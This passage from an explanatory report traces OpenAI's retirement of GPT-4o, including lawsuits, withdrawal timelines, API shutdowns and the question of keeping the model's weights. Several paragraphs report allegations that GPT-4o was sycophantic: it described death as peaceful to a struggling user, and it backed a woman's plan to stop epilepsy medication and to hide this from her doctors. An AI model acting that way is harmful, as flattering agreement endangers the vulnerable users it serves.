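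The son's estate is suing separately in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss that case on 13 April 2026, but he decided only that it differed enough from the Adams case for both to continue. Neither judge ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to a death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

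State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed suit in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. They accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, endangering children and misleading consumers about safety, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want courts to order changes to the chatbot and impose penalties. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states used the same lawyers and long identical passages. Their suits are therefore closer to one shared argument than to eight independent conclusions. By then OpenAI also faced dozens of private suits, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), though some of these concern violence against others, and not all concern GPT-4o.

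OpenAI disputes the claims. In the Raine case it denied responsibility and attributed any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. It answered the states by pointing to parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged GPT-4o's failings by early August 2025, so it is harder to argue that use in later conversations was unforeseeable.

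### Deaths after the August restoration

At least two suits concern conversations that took place after OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. Stephanie Gray filed one of them. Her son, Austin Gordon, had told ChatGPT about his mental health struggles. She alleges that in late October 2025 ChatGPT described the end of existence to him as peaceful and told him not to be afraid, according to CBS News. He died within days. In her complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, she asks for safeguards across OpenAI's products, "especially ChatGPT model 4o."

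By then OpenAI had been testing the safety router for a month. If Gray's account is accurate, the router either missed these messages or passed them to a model that did no better. OpenAI's logs should show which happened. They are needed because the router can switch models for individual messages, so the model named in the menu may not have written the reply.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October, alleging that GPT-4o helped her come off her medication without medical supervision and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) summarizes a New York Times review of more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT. The newspaper counted at least 158 times when she expressed concern about what she was doing, and reported that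 the chatbot told her not to worry.

By this account, the model supported Wan's plan even when she doubted it, which would be sycophancy without the extravagant praise of April 2025. A router that detects emotional distress might not react to a calm question about medicine.

Her parents also cite OpenAI's Model Spec. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the Spec treats the ban on reproducing copyrighted text as a rule that users can't override, but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. The parents say OpenAI therefore knew how to build the protection their daughter needed. However, an absolute ban on discussing medication would also stop a chatbot from explaining a leaflet or urging someone to go back to their doctor.

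OpenAI called Wan's death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. The model, GPT-4o, was still in ChatGPT's menu when she sent her last message on 11 February, and OpenAI removed it two days later.

If OpenAI had not restored GPT-4o in August, neither Gordon nor Wan could have chosen it in the app on those dates. This does not establish whether another model would have treated them better. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the parents of Habib, who was from Lebanon, are suing OpenAI over conversations from January to April 2026. Most of those conversations took place after GPT-4o had left ChatGPT, and the article does not name the model. Retiring GPT-4o may have reduced the risk, but suits like this one suggest that the families' lawyers do not think it ended the risk.

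### The second withdrawal

According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had set no date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it announced in November 2025 that it would remove the chat version of the model from the API. On 29 January 2026, it set 13 February as the date for removing the model from ChatGPT.

OpenAI also withdrew several other models that day, including the original GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking, which had replaced GPT-4o in August. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, customers on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up with its own instructions. They had 64 days' notice, compared with 15 for individual subscribers. Existing conversations moved to newer models.

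| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to individual users | None | 15 days |
| Replacement | GPT-5, launched that day | GPT-5.2, which most people were already using |
| Control over tone | Four preset personalities | Base styles such as "Friendly," with separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm |
| Who lost GPT-4o | Nearly everyone on ChatGPT | Paying users who still chose it |
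| After the protests | Back within days for paying users | No restoration |

Fifteen days is hard to describe as the "plenty of notice" Altman had promised. OpenAI had given GPT-4's users 20 days, even though nobody had yet protested about losing a model.

The adjustable tone addresses part of the August complaint, since users can now ask for the empathy that Keeman and Keeman had drawn from newer models with a system prompt. It doesn't restore the particular phrasing people were used to, or help someone who believes that a companion exists only in GPT-4o. OpenAI presented GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as improved in response to GPT-4o's users, but it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, so anyone who had switched to that model had to move again within four weeks.

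### Why OpenAI did not reverse itself again

The #keep4o protest was busier in February than it had been in August, but OpenAI held to its decision.

Unlike the complaints in August, the protest gave the company no new information. In January OpenAI wrote that it knew losing GPT-4o would "feel frustrating for some users," so it had already taken their anger into account.

The February protesters also had fewer allies than those in August, when users who didn't care about GPT-4o complained too because the new router had failed and their message limits had shrunk. The February retirement affected only people who still chose one of the retired models, and OpenAI put the share choosing GPT-4o at 0.1 percent of users a day.

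The lawsuits probably mattered too, although OpenAI didn't mention them in its notice. It cited better models and low usage, and raised no safety concern about GPT-4o. The hearing on grouping the suits took place on 30 January, the day after the announcement, but the timing proves little, since OpenAI had retired other old models in the same way. Still, restoring GPT-4o a second time would have meant offering a model that a dozen sets of plaintiffs were blaming in court, with far more public evidence against it than in August.

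If safety had been OpenAI's main reason, it could have withdrawn the model at once, as it did with the April update. Instead, it kept GPT-4o available to subscribers for 15 more days and to some organizations for two months. Wan's last message came during those 15 days. Advance notice is kind to people who depend on a model, but it also prolongs their exposure to its faults.

### What remains in the API

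Developers could still request GPT-4o through the API after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. OpenAI has been shutting down the GPT-4o models in the API in stages.

| Shutdown date | Models | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2026 | "chatgpt-4o-latest," the chat version | About 3 months |
| 23 July 2026 | Previews of GPT-4o for audio and web search | About 3 months |
| 23 October 2026 | Snapshot of May 2024 | About 6 months |
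| 11 December 2026 | GPT-5 | 6 months |
| 14 January 2027 | Snapshots of August and November 2024 | 3 months |
| 20 January 2027 | GPT-4o's audio and real-time voice models | 6 months |

People who had moved to the API to keep using the chat version could use it for only four more days after access through the app ended. *Deprecation notice*, a copy of an email that OpenAI sent to developers, is the source for the July closures. OpenAI announced the closure of the May 2024 snapshot on 22 April 2026, along with others. The snapshot is no longer listed among the upcoming shutdowns, so OpenAI has presumably closed it.

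Only the August and November 2024 snapshots of the ordinary GPT-4o are left, and OpenAI recommends that developers replace them with the newer GPT-6 Luna. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples, will shut down on the same day. Losing a fine-tuned model can be worse for a business than losing a prompt, because the business will have to repeat the training on another model, and OpenAI is also winding down the service that lets customers fine-tune models themselves.

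OpenAI gave three months' notice, half of what its policy promises for these snapshots. The policy makes exceptions for safety and compliance, but OpenAI cited neither in its list. Someone complained in the title of a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice," but the thread had no replies by mid-November. OpenAI gave the notice on 14 October, the day the eight states sued, which is probably a coincidence because GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini are closing on the same schedule.

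OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5 in the API on 11 December 2026, 34 days before the last GPT-4o snapshots. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, will have lasted 16 months in the API, compared with 29 for the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. Users who moved to GPT-5, as OpenAI hoped, have also had to move again. Developers have asked on the same forum for replacements for GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1, so complaints about losing a familiar model are not limited to GPT-4o.

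### Keeping the weights

After January, the campaign's remaining hope is that OpenAI will publish GPT-4o's text-only weights, or at least not delete them. OpenAI addressed neither request in its January notice or in its help page on the retirement. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's voice and image features use models with a base similar to GPT-4o's, and that these models would stay. Publishing GPT-4o's weights could therefore expose much of how those models work, which may be one obstacle.

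Keeping a model's weights is cheap. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size, but a model with 200 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model for the public is expensive because its weights have to stay in the memory of many GPUs at all hours. It also needs compatible software and engineers to notice when something fails. In 2025, three bugs at Anthropic caused models to give bad answers even though their weights were sound. A model brought back from storage after several years would run on newer machines and software, with a new system prompt, and might not behave as people remembered even if every weight was the same.

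In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly because some users value particular models and researchers can still learn from old ones. Anthropic still retires models, because the cost of keeping them available to the public grows with the number it runs, but preserving the weights lets it reverse a retirement later. The commitment leaves open what would happen to the weights if Anthropic failed or another company bought it.

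OpenAI offers some developers dedicated capacity, which goes further than storage because the model stays in use. But they have to arrange it with the sales team, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee it. A large company might be able to get such a deal, but the option is of little use to a person with a $20 subscription.

OpenAI may have to keep some of GPT-4o's weights in any case. Plaintiffs who say that a particular version harmed someone will want experts to test it, and parties to a lawsuit in the United States generally have to preserve relevant evidence. Such private testing would not make the model available to users again.

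Any promise to keep "GPT-4o" would also have to list the versions it covers. After August 2025, most subscribers probably had the late March version, which OpenAI never offered as a dated snapshot, so an archive of the API's three snapshots would not contain it.
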